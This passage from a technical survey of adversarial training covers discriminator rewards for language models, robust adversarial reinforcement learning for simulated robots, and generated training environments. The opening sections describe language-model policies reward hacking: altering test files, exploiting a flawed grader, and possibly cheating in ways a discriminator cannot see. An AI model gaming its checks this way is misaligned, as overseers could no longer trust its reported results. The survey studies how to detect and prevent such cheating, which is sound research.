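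They attribute this to the penalty working token by token, while cheating is a property of the whole answer. An answer with an altered test can reuse most of the tokens and local patterns of an honest one, so its KL divergence stays low. The discriminator gives the complete answer a single score and can learn to give weight to the altered test.

A rough calculation shows that the penalty was small compared with the reward. Suppose the fine-tuned model cheats in 10% of its answers, as the demonstrators did. A policy that reproduces only those answers has a KL divergence from the fine-tuned model of $\log 10$, or about 2.3, over the whole answer. At $\beta=0.01$ the penalty is 0.023, while the reward for passing the test is 1. If the fine-tuned model cheated only once in 1,000 answers, the penalty would still be only 0.07. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty with $\beta$ up to 0.01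 fails on this task, but it doesn't show whether a much stronger one would also fail.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested a KL penalty on a different coding task with a flawed grader. Without the penalty, the model exploited the grader in 49.8% of its answers under the system prompt used in training. Increasing the penalty's weight suppressed the exploit, but mainly because it also prevented useful learning. Accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. With a KL penalty, the trainer therefore has to choose between allowing harmful changes and blocking useful ones. A discriminator can tell them apart if the demonstrations show the difference.

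The KL penalty, which takes much less compute, is still useful alongside a discriminator. Both GAD and VARL's story experiment include a weak one, with $\beta=0.001$. Damani and colleagues kept it for stories because Llama models did not train stably without it.

### What the discriminator reads

A discriminator uses whatever difference is easiest to detect. When Damani and colleagues gave it complete stories, it relied heavily on their length. The policy's stories then swung between longer and shorter, and the judge preferred them less often. This looks like the cycling in the earlier examples. If the policy's stories are too long, the discriminator can identify them by their length, so the policy shortens them until they are short enough to identify.

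Damani and colleagues solved the problem by having another language model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and giving the discriminator only the summary. Training became steadier and the judge's ratings rose. However, the policy learns to imitate only what the summary covers, so anything left out can drift.

VARL needs several other stabilising measures. The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps. After that, it updates only when its accuracy on the newest answers falls below 80%, so that it doesn't become too strong. It trains only on answers that pass the check, half of them recent and half drawn from the whole run, which keeps it from forgetting old tricks. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that these measures reduced the instability but didn't eliminate it. Other limitations they list are the choice of what the discriminator reads and the need for both a check and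 a moderate number of demonstrations.

### Doing without a check

Several methods train the policy without a program that checks correctness. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a single language model as both policy and critic. The critic receives a question with an expert's answer and the policy's answer, reasons about them, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward for picking correctly, and the policy gets one when the critic picks the wrong answer. A tie gives both a partial reward, so the critic doesn't have to guess when the answers are equally good.

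The table shows the percentage of correct answers for this method, RARO, for the best alternative without a checker, and for ordinary reinforcement learning with a checker. The Countdown task is to make 24 from four numbers. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems.

| Task and model size | Best alternative without a checker | RARO | With a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
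| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

Training with the critic worked almost as well as training with the checker on Countdown, where checking an answer is far easier than finding one. On DeepMath, where checking can be as hard as solving the problem, training with the critic scored 7 to 10 points lower. In poetry, which has no objective check, the 7-billion-parameter model's poem beat the human poem in 25% of GPT-5's comparisons, compared with 5.9% for the best alternative of that size.

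RARO also depends on its stabilising measures. Half of the critic's training examples come from a store of the policy's past answers. Without this store, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks to fool the critic, and the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as plain fine-tuning. Even with every measure in place, rewards oscillated during poetry training, though they rose overall.

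Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to stop the discriminator from judging style. Their positive examples include the policy's own solutions when the final answer matches the expert's, and their negative examples include expert solutions with deliberately added errors. The design is sensible, but comparing final answers is close to checking correctness, so the method would be harder to apply to stories or advice.

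Training with a discriminator beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. The results depended strongly on how often the discriminator gave a score. Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% on school mathematics problems with one score at the end of each solution, but only 38.4% with a score for every token. Fine-tuning reached 70.1%. Fanconi and colleagues also found runs in which the learned reward rose without a lasting gain in accuracy, so a rising reward does not show that training is working. After training, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions was more accurate than choosing one at random in 26 of 27 settings.

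*Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) also uses one model for both roles. In its method, SGALM, the model writes new problems with solutions and then judges whether each example is real or fake. SGALM raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on school mathematics from 68.0% to 72.7%, compared with 68.6% for fine-tuning. On a small set of programming problems, the gain from 72.4% to 75.1% is close to the margin of error.

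After one round, the model was better at discriminating than at generating. It gave real examples an average probability above 0.9 of being real, and its own examples less than 0.2. To keep training going, Wu and colleagues standardised the scores within each batch, so that only differences between generated examples mattered. They report no mode collapse, although 28% of the generated mathematics problems began with a bakery, a pattern similar to the untrained model's.

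RLAC trains a language model against a critic that names one likely flaw in each answer, such as a wrong date. An outside tool then checks whether the flaw is real. The critic earns a reward only for real flaws, so it gains nothing by reacting to style. In eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, 88.9% of the facts were correct after training with RLAC, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every fact and needed 5.7 times as many checks. RLAC is adversarial training but not strictly a GAN, since the critic does not compare the answers with reference data.

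### Repairing the reward model first

Before training the policy, Bukharin and colleagues train an adversary to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. Such disagreement suggests that the answer is unusual and that the first model is wrong. Human judges confirmed this for 79 to 100% of the examples, depending on the reward model.

Bukharin and colleagues next added about 1,000 of these answers to the preference data, each as the worse answer in a pair, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. They then froze the reward model and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Its best performance improved only slightly, so the main benefit is that training stays safe for longer.

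Because the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, the two cannot get stuck in a cycle of adapting to each other. However, the policy may later find a weakness that the adversary missed, particularly one that both reward models share. The procedure took 672 processor-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Using many more than 1,000 adversarial answers made results worse, probably because the answers were too similar.

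### How far the results carry

Almost all of this evidence comes from small open models. GAD's largest student has 14 billion parameters, VARL's largest policy has 8 billion, and RARO's has 7 billion. The more recent *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses a model with 0.6 billion parameters to compare a discriminator's reward, an exact check and their product on multiplication problems. No leading laboratory appears to have published a technical report in 2026 that describes training its main models with a co-trained discriminator. This is weak evidence about what the laboratories do, since they do not disclose all their methods.

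The benefits do not shrink as models grow, at least within the range tested. GAD's lead over ordinary distillation was 1.4, 1.6 and 1.5 points for the three Qwen students, in order of size. RARO's lead on DeepMath rose from 3.6 points for the smallest model to 8.2 for the largest. A larger policy can be trained with a larger discriminator, which may recognise subtler forms of cheating.

There are stronger reasons than size to doubt that these methods will work for more capable models. GAD needs a teacher stronger than the student, and the most capable models have none. If a policy becomes better than its demonstrators, a discriminator can score its answers lower because they differ from the demonstrations. VARL limits this problem by using the check to determine which answers are correct, but on tasks without a check the discriminator would limit the policy's improvement much as a KL penalty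 does. The cheating in these experiments, such as altering a test file or writing a very long answer, was also easy to recognise from the text. A capable model might cheat in a way that leaves its answers looking like good demonstrations, and a discriminator that receives only the answers could not detect it.

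## Simulated control against a disturbing adversary

Pinto and colleagues' method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), trains a policy against an adversary that applies disturbances. Researchers still use it as a baseline nine years later.

### Modelling errors as extra forces

RARL relies on the hypothesis that a change in friction or mass acts much like an extra force. Rougher ground, for example, adds forces at the points of contact that oppose the motion.

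The equivalence is exact for a block that a motor pushes along a frictionless surface. Suppose the block has mass $m$ in the simulator and the motor pushes with force $F$. If the true mass is $m'$, the real block accelerates at $F/m'$. The simulated block accelerates equally fast if the simulator adds the force

$$w=-\Big(1-\frac{m}{m'}\Big)F$$

If the real block is 50% heavier, $w$ is a third of the motor's force and points the other way.

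So to imitate a heavier block, an adversary has to match its push to the motor's force at every moment, and it may not have enough force when the motor pushes hard. The adversary also has to push on the part whose mass differs. In Pinto and colleagues' experiments with Hopper, a one-legged robot, the adversary pushes only on the foot, but the tests change the mass of the torso. Pushes on the foot can't fully reproduce a heavier torso, so only an experiment can show whether they prepare the policy for one.

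One could instead list the uncertain quantities, such as mass and friction, and train on many combinations of them. Pinto and colleagues chose forces because they considered it infeasible to list every way training and test conditions might differ.

### Two players and a limit on force

At each step, both players observe the state and act at the same time. They take turns training, each for a set number of updates. Both use trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), as GAIL does, to limit the KL divergence of each update.

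The force limit comes from a measure of risk. Pinto and colleagues want a policy that does well in the worst variants of its environment, not just on average, and they express this as the conditional value at risk:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\big[G \mid G\le Q_\alpha(G)\big]$$

Here $G$ is the policy's return in a randomly drawn variant, and $Q_\alpha(G)$ is the return that a share $\alpha$ of the variants do not exceed. With 100 equally likely variants and $\alpha=0.1$, the objective is the average return in the worst ten. Maximizing it directly requires finding the worst variants first. RARL leaves that search to the adversary and replaces $\alpha$ with the largest force the adversary may apply. A higher force limit corresponds to a smaller $\alpha$ and so a more pessimistic objective.

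The correspondence is loose, so the force limit is a poor measure of robustness by itself. The worst 10% means the same in every task, but a push of 5 newtons might topple a light robot and hardly move a heavy one. The policy's return at a given limit also depends on how well the adversary has learned to use its force. For this reason, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, chose their training settings based on how the policy performed with a separate set of changed masses and frictions.

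### Results on five simulated bodies

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with TRPO alone, each from a different random seed. The table gives the average return and standard deviation of the best policy from each group when no adversary is present. Swimmer is a three-part body that moves through a thick liquid.

| Body | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO alone | RARL |
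|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | middle of the pole | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | torso and both feet | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | foot | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 3,590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | both feet | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |

Without the adversary, RARL's best policies outperformed the baseline's on two of the five tasks, by 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on Walker2d. They tied on the pendulum and scored about 1% lower on Swimmer and Hopper. The paper's abstract states more broadly that RARL outperforms the baseline even without the adversary.

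The averages over all 50 seeds fit the claim better, since RARL's was higher on all four of the harder tasks. Both results can hold if the adversary mainly makes bad runs rarer. Suppose a successful run returns 3,600 and a failed one 1,000. If the number of successes in 50 runs rises from 30 to 45, the average return rises from 2,560 to 3,340, while the best return stays at 3,600. Pinto and colleagues note that ordinary training rarely produces a stable walk on Walker2d, and when they ranked the runs by return, RARL had a clear advantage on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper. This benefit matters most to someone who can do only a few runs, because someone with 50 can keep the best one.

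For the next test, they fixed each finished policy and trained a new adversary against it. RARL's policies did better, which is unsurprising, since they had trained against similar opponents. The tests with changed physics are more informative. Policies trained with one mass and one friction coefficient were run with other values, and RARL's kept higher returns. When both changed together, on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL's policies did better for most combinations.

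The adversary's pushes on the pendulum made physical sense. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart moved fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up to stay beneath it. A push the other way would have been less effective, because the cart could have countered it by slowing down.

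The main gap in the design is that the only baseline had no disturbance. Random pushes of the same size might have helped as much without a second agent. Later work such as *Taming the Adversary* (2026) includes a baseline trained with random forces.

### Adversaries and natural changes

Testing a policy against a trained adversary provides different information from testing it with a heavier torso. If the adversary makes the policy fail, a harmful disturbance exists within the permitted limits, but the test does not show how often such a disturbance would occur naturally. If the policy does not fail, either it is robust or the adversary trained badly. A test with a heavier torso measures the return at that mass, regardless of the adversary, but not at untested masses or combinations.

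Natural changes also tend to persist, and a single adversary may prepare a policy poorly for that. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary always blows from the north in a given state, the robot learns to lean north in that state. Without the adversary it still leans north, and may fall over. An adversary that draws its force at random at every step does little better, because the robot can learn that the wind cancels out on average. Neither adversary prepares the robot for a strong wind that blows all day from a side it doesn't know in advance.

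Vinitsky and colleagues trained several adversaries and drew one at random for each attempt, so that if the policy overfits to one, another can exploit the weakness. In tests on Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah with ten seeds, a single adversary did not consistently make policies robust to changed dynamics, and new adversaries could easily exploit the policies it produced. Training against several adversaries gave better results, comparable to those of domain randomisation. This is respectable because the domain randomisation baseline had trained directly on the ranges of mass and friction that the team used to select settings.

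The adversaries of Vinitsky and colleagues add to the policy's own actions, but many changes in mass or friction can't be reproduced that way. An adversary can instead set physical quantities directly, as in the adapted version of RARL in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022). *RRLS*, a benchmark by Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), tests the two approaches separately. One set of tests applies pushes like those of Pinto and colleagues, and another varies up to three physical quantities, such as a humanoid's torso mass between 0.1 and 16. But an adversary that sets masses doesn't help against changes nobody anticipated, and forces were originally used to cover such changes.

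### Robustness without naming the disturbance

Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues (2021) object in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* that adversarial methods generally require the designer to specify the kind of disturbance in advance, and that researchers then test policies against the same kind. They argue that, in practice, nobody can specify most of the changes a policy will meet.

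Their alternative leaves the simulator alone and puts the adversary inside the learning algorithm. Soft actor-critic learns the value of an action from the reward $r$ and the estimated value of what follows. Stanton and colleagues shift the next state $s'$ by a small vector $\delta$ before they compute that estimate:

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s'+\delta,a'), \qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\,|\,s'+\delta)$$

The adversary chooses $\delta$ to make the estimate as low as possible. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 100 whose worst neighbour is worth 60, perhaps because the robot is about to lose its balance there. Another action leads to a state worth 90 whose worst neighbour is worth 88. Ordinary training leads the policy to choose the first action, while adversarial training leads it to choose the second because its worst case is better.

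The adversary is a simple linear function, and the length of $\delta$ is at most $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007, in units of each measurement's usual variation. To avoid cycles, Stanton and colleagues trained two adversaries and drew one for each attempt. After training, they changed body mass and friction, using ten seeds per method. On Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, the adversarially trained policies kept high returns over a wider range of masses and frictions, with almost no extra training time. The results on HalfCheetah and Humanoid were, in their words, "less satisfactory".

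They also tried random shifts and shifts along the gradient of the value estimate. The gradient shifts should in theory do the most harm, but the linear adversary gave the most consistent gains. They suspect the gradient often points to where the value estimate is wrong rather than to where the robot is in danger.

The designer no longer has to name a mechanism such as wind or friction, but still has to guess how large $\delta$ may be, and no single value worked for all five bodies. Even a perfect solution would guarantee performance only under changes that a shift of that size can reproduce. Making a body much heavier probably shifts the next state by far more than 0.007, so the guarantee doesn't explain the good results with heavier bodies.

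### Random and learned disturbances of the same size

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado et al., October 2026) compares random and learned disturbances within the same limits. The policy lands a simulated spacecraft on the Moon by choosing the direction and strength of its thrust. The disturbances are an outside force on the craft, a small error in thrust direction, and a loss of engine efficiency.

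Training had three phases. The policy first learned to land without disturbances and then practised with random ones of increasing strength. In the last phase, training alternated between the policy and an adversary that controlled all three disturbances. The adversary could not exceed the limits of the random phase, and it could change each disturbance only a little per step, so its attacks built up gradually, as real faults often do.

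Against this adversary, the randomly trained policy landed less precisely because of the order of the disturbances, none of which was larger than those in its training. If a disturbance can point in four directions and each step draws one independently, the chance that a given run of ten steps shares a direction is about 1 in 262,000. A learned adversary can produce such a run every time. A designer could also get steady pushes by drawing one random direction per attempt, so the result is evidence against independent draws at each step more than against random disturbances in general.

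Leiva-Vélez and colleagues then removed the adversary and tested each policy on 100 landings per setting. The disturbances had a fixed strength and a random direction for each landing. The adversarially trained policy was more robust when disturbances were strong but lost some precision when they were mild. The researchers suggest mixing calm, random and adversarial attempts throughout training.

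They call the work preliminary, and there are further reasons for caution. The adversarially trained policy had an extra phase of training, which could account for part of its lead. It also receives the current disturbances as input, whereas a real craft would have to estimate them. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues describe the game as zero-sum, but the adversary's reward is the final distance from the landing site, while the policy's reward depends on steady progress and low thrust. The theoretical guarantee of a zero-sum equilibrium therefore does not apply.

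### Instability within the permitted limits

None of these experiments shows whether adversarial training delivers the worst-case protection that motivates it. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, tested this on systems simple enough for classical control theory to provide a guarantee. In each system, a known bound limits the disturbance $w$ in proportion to the state $x$ and the control signal $u$:

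$$\|w\|\le\|Cx+Du\|$$

where $C$ and $D$ are known matrices.

Their own method, which does not train against an adversary, first computes a robust linear controller and a quantity $V(x)$ that works like stored energy. $V$ is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and the system is stable if $V$ keeps falling fast enough. A neural network then proposes an action. If $V$ might not fall fast enough under the worst permitted disturbance, the method replaces the action with the nearest one that ensures it does.

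In a one-variable example, the state $x$ changes at the rate $u+w$, where $u$ is the control action and the disturbance $w$ is at most half the size of $x$. The method requires $V=x^2$ to fall at a rate of at least $V$. At $x=2$ the worst disturbance is $+1$, and the condition becomes $4(u+1)\le-4$, so $u$ must be $-2$ or lower. The method therefore leaves a network output of $-3$ alone but changes $-1.5$ to $-2$. The same rule applies during training, so even a half-trained network cannot destabilise the system.

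The table gives the average loss over 50 attempts, where lower is better. In each cell, the first number is for ordinary conditions and the second is for a disturbance, within the bound, that Donti and colleagues optimised against the controller being tested. A microgrid is a small local power network.

| System | PPO | Robust linear controller | RARL | PPO with corrected actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
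| Random system, $D=0$ | 21 / unstable | 253 / 1,009 | 27 / unstable | 33 / 2,321 |
| Random system, $D\neq0$ | 82 / unstable | 199 / 1,900 | 147 / unstable | 80 / 1,669 |
| Cart and pole | 7.2 / 172.1 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.3 / 41.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Quadrotor | 7.7 / 137.6 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
| Microgrid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 2.17 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

RARL clearly helped. PPO alone became unstable on three systems and RARL on two, and RARL cut the worst-case loss by more than half on the cart and the quadrotor. On the microgrid, it even had a lower worst-case loss than the method with the guarantee. But on both random systems, its policies diverged under permitted disturbances, and they were frequently unstable when Donti and colleagues tested them during training. This fits the linear-quadratic analysis, in which alternating updates could move towards instability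 even with exact gradients.

The corrected policies are not always the best, but they stay stable as long as the bound on the model's errors is right. The designer must know this bound and have a robust linear controller to start from. Both may be hard to get for a walking robot, and Donti and colleagues describe their own test systems as simple by modern standards.

### Computing the worst case directly

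If the set of possible disturbances has a simple form, an algorithm can compute the worst one without training an opponent to find it. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Wang and Zou, 2021) assumes that the environment usually behaves as in training, but that with probability $\kappa$ an opponent may move the agent to any state. The worst choice is then always the state with the highest expected future cost.

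They build this into Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated future cost for each pair of state and action. After an action with cost $c$ that leads to state $s'$, the table entry moves towards

$$c+\gamma(1-\kappa)V(s')+\gamma\kappa\max_x V(x)$$

where $V(x)$ is the lowest cost in the table for state $x$. Let $c=1$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\kappa=0.1$, and suppose that the next state has an expected cost of 5 and the worst state one of 20. Ordinary Q-learning moves the entry towards 5.5, and the robust version towards 6.85. Wang and Zou proved that the table converges to the best worst-case values, and that this takes no more data than ordinary Q-learning, up to a constant factor. No comparable proof exists for RARL with neural networks.

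In Taxi, a small grid world where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, RARL's adversary chose the next state with probability $\kappa$. Under worst-case moves, robust Q-learning earned a higher and less variable reward than RARL. Both methods were looking for the solution of the same game, so the result suggests that RARL's alternating training found it less reliably. However, the comparison covers only one task, and the test used exactly the disturbance that robust Q-learning computes. No natural change could carry a taxi to an arbitrary square, and robust Q-learning's maximum over all states is impractical to compute for a robot with continuous positions and velocities.

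### Estimating an attack from existing data

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, September 2026) avoids the trained adversary in larger tasks as well. It protects a policy against false observations, such as those from a manipulated sensor, while the body and its surroundings stay the same. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) treats robustness to altered inputs and to altered dynamics as separate problems, and success at one does not imply success at the other.

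The method, Advis, starts from the trajectories that ordinary training collects anyway. For each recorded state, it computes how far the policy's output could move if every measurement were off by up to a fixed amount. From this it derives a pessimistic policy $\pi_{\text{wc}}$, which gives good actions the lowest probability an attack could cause and bad actions the highest. It then estimates the return under attack by reweighting the $N$ recorded trajectories:

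$$\hat J=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_iG_i, \qquad w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{wc}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

$G_i$ is the return of trajectory $i$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced it. Suppose two trajectories returned 100 and 20, and an attack would halve the probability of the first and multiply that of the second by 1.5. The estimated return falls from 60 to 40. Training then either raises this estimate or reduces the gap between it and the normal return.

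The weights are hard to control because they are products of ratios over many steps. Over 200 steps, a ratio of 0.98 at every step gives a weight of 0.018, while a ratio of 1.02 gives 52. Andam and colleagues therefore use short trajectory segments and lower-variance estimators, and they increase the attack size slowly during training.

The table compares Advis with two methods that train an adversary (SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA) and two that penalise sensitivity to false observations (SA-Reg and Radial). Each cell shows the return without an attack, followed by the return under the most damaging attack.

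| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis had the best worst-case return on all three bodies. On HalfCheetah, it led the methods with a trained adversary by a wide margin, but its lead over Radial was far too small to be meaningful, given three training seeds and large standard deviations. The tradeoff is a lower return when there is no attack. On Hopper, Advis scored 2,600, compared with 3,555 for SA-Reg. With similar batch sizes, Advis took about two thirds as long to train as SA-ATLA and just over a third as long as PA-ATLA.

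Advis needs no trained adversary for training, but Andam and colleagues tested each agent against 2,328 trained attackers, where earlier work had used between 30 and about 200. The settings that produced the strongest attackers against one agent were mostly different from those that worked best against another, so an agent can look robust only because nobody tuned an attacker for it. Averaging over all attackers can also mislead. In one comparison of five agents, the one with the best average return still failed catastrophically against a few attackers. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting either the worst result or the average over the worst few per cent of attackers. The latter is the conditional value at risk from which RARL started. Testing six methods this thoroughly took about 8,300 processor-hours per body, so few studies are likely to match it.

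## Generated environments, observations and training data

A generator can supply training material, such as synthetic records of experience, altered images or complete environments, whereas an adversary that pushes on a robot changes what happens during an attempt. Synthetic records mainly save time, while altered images and new environments are meant to make the policy more robust.

### Synthetic experience and test conditions

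A policy that learns on a live telephone network gets new data slowly, and its exploratory actions can disrupt the service. Huang, Ley and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Experience Replay Generation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, therefore used a GAN to generate records for pre-training a policy, each containing a state, an action, the reward and the next state. An ordinary GAN may produce records in which the next state doesn't follow from the state and action. For example, a pole might lean left at one step and far to the right at the next. To prevent this, they trained another network, the enhancer, on real data to predict the reward and next state. A KL term penalises the generator when its records differ from those predictions.

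The enhanced GAN was tested only on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The GAN and the enhancer were trained on 500 recorded attempts with random actions, and a policy was then updated on 6,000 batches of synthetic records. For a fair comparison, the policy without pre-training got 500 extra attempts. Pre-training with the enhanced GAN made early learning about 20% more sample-efficient than no pre-training and about 5% more than pre-training with an ordinary GAN.

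The main gap in this evidence is that Huang and colleagues did not compare pre-training on the synthetic records with pre-training on the 500 real attempts. A GAN cannot add facts about the environment that its data lack, so the real records might have worked just as well. The synthetic records also imitate random actions, which creates an off-policy mismatch. This mismatch is probably small at first, because an untrained policy also acts almost at random, but it would grow if training on these records continued.

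A GAN can also supply conditions for testing a finished policy. The University of Texas at Austin describes a 2021 paper by Khayatian, Nagy and Bollinger in *Energy and Buildings* that uses a GAN to turn past data into a new dataset for judging how robust reinforcement learning agents are to uncertainties. Conditions that resemble the past are more plausible than ones an unrestricted adversary might choose, but they are also a milder test. If the records cover ten mild summers, good results are weak evidence that a policy would cope with a heatwave. Mode collapse would make the test milder still, because the generator would leave out the rarer conditions in the records.

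### Images restyled to mislead the policy

A policy that learns from images may rely on details irrelevant to its task. If most training levels that require a left turn happen to have a green background, the policy may learn to turn left whenever it sees green. In *Adversarial Style Transfer for Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rahman and Xue (2023) trained a generator to expose such reliance.

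Their method, ARPO, first sorts recorded images into three groups by appearance. The generator redraws an image from one group in the style of another, and a discriminator learns to tell the redrawn images from real ones. The generator must also be able to translate its image back into the original, which discourages it from erasing the content. To this image-translation GAN, Rahman and Xue add a reward for changing the policy's behaviour:

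$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x')\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is the restyled one. The generator is trained to increase this divergence, while the policy is trained to reduce it and earn a high reward. Suppose the policy chooses between left and right, and goes left with probability 0.9 on the original image but 0.6 on the restyled one. The divergence is then 0.23, and the policy can lower it by ignoring the background. Ignoring the whole image would also lower the divergence, but the policy would then earn little reward. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this term compares one policy's responses to two images, so it doesn't keep the policy close to a fixed reference policy.

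Rahman and Xue tested ARPO on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. The policies trained on 200 levels of each game and were then tested on levels from the full range, with three runs per method. The baselines were ordinary PPO and RAD, which adds random coloured patches to the images. ARPO had the highest average score on the training levels in ten games, but on the test levels it led in only five. PPO led in seven and RAD in four. In Miner, ARPO scored 6.5 on the test levels and PPO 6.0, but in Bossfight ARPO scored 2.9, PPO 6.4 and RAD 7.2.

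A method that removes reliance on irrelevant details should help most on unseen levels, so these results only weakly support ARPO's rationale. One possible reason is that the generator also changed the texture of important objects, which might hide information the policy needs. ARPO did better than PPO on a simulated walker with videos playing in the background, though the results varied a lot between runs. The next section covers work that uses image-translation GANs to make simulated images look real before a policy moves to a physical robot.

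### Harder objects from a learned model

Unlike restyling, which leaves the task unchanged, *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021) generates new scenes and objects that are harder for the current policy. Its method, DRAGEN, starts with a dataset of environments, such as 3D models of objects to grasp. An autoencoder learns to compress each environment into a short list of numbers, called its code, and to rebuild the environment from that code. Changing a mug's code slightly might produce a mug with a smaller opening.

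A second network learns to predict from the code how badly the current policy will do. DRAGEN then changes an environment's code $z$, starting from its original value $z_0$, to increase

$$\tilde C(z)-\lambda\, d(z,z_0)$$

where $\tilde C$ is the predicted cost, $d$ is the distance between the codes and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method penalises that distance. The predictor is necessary because the simulator gives no derivative of the true cost. Ren and Majumdar also limit how fast the predicted cost can change with the code, so that environments with similar codes have similar predicted difficulty. The decoder turns the altered codes into new environments, the policy trains on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle repeats 30 times.

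DRAGEN is adversarial but not a GAN, since it has no discriminator. Ren and Majumdar suggest that a GAN might produce finer detail than their autoencoder.

In one experiment, a policy had to swing up a pendulum using images from a camera that faced a backdrop with a landmark on it. When the landmark was farther from the centre than in training, the policy trained with DRAGEN's generated images scored 0.577, compared with 0.517 for training without generated images. The early generated images varied in colour as well as in the landmark's size and position. Later ones varied mainly in size and position, because the policy had stopped responding to colour.

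Ren and Majumdar also tested whether DRAGEN's adversarial search helps more than simply adding new images. Using handwritten digits as backdrops, they changed the codes at random, by about as much as DRAGEN does. For the digit 6, random changes scored 0.755, about the same as adding a noise pattern to the images (0.750), while DRAGEN scored 0.842. Random changes also scored lower than DRAGEN for the other six digits, though only barely for the digit 3.

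One baseline for grasping was domain randomisation, which here meant joining simple shapes at random into new objects. Ren and Majumdar trained the policies in simulation and tested three per method on a real robot arm with 40 common objects. The table sums the results of each method's three policies. EGAD is an existing collection of varied, mostly unrealistic objects.

| Source of extra training objects | Successful grasps out of 120 |
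|---|---|
| DRAGEN | 116 |
| EGAD | 109 |
| Domain randomisation | 108 |
| None | 101 |

DRAGEN's lead over domain randomisation is only eight grasps, but it is consistent. Its worst policy picked up 38 of the 40 objects, one more than the best policy from any other method. DRAGEN also trained in about six hours, compared with eight for domain randomisation. Its theoretical bound is less useful than these results because it covers the worst-case *predicted* cost, and the predictor can be wrong.

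### Rewarding tasks that are hard but solvable

DRAGEN's penalty on distance keeps the new environments close to a realistic dataset. Without such a dataset, a generator that only minimises the policy's return can make the task impossible, for instance by walling off the goal of a maze. The policy then learns nothing because every action earns the same return.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, solve this problem by training a second agent, the antagonist, alongside the policy. In their method, PAIRED, each round has four steps:

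1. The environment generator builds a maze on a grid with 13 × 13 free squares. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks of wall.
2. The policy and the antagonist both attempt this maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates the policy's regret as the antagonist's best return minus the policy's average return.
4. Training updates the generator and the antagonist to increase this gap, and the policy to reduce it.

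Neither agent can earn anything in an impossible maze, so the gap is zero and the generator gains nothing from building one.

The reward formula also favours mazes that are only slightly too hard. An agent that reaches the goal after $M$ steps earns $1-0.9M/T$, where $T$ is the step limit. Suppose $T=250$ and the generator can choose between four mazes:

| Maze | Policy's return | Antagonist's return | Estimated regret |
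|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.91 (25 steps) | 0.93 (20 steps) | 0.02 |
| One detour | 0 (fails) | 0.82 (50 steps) | 0.82 |
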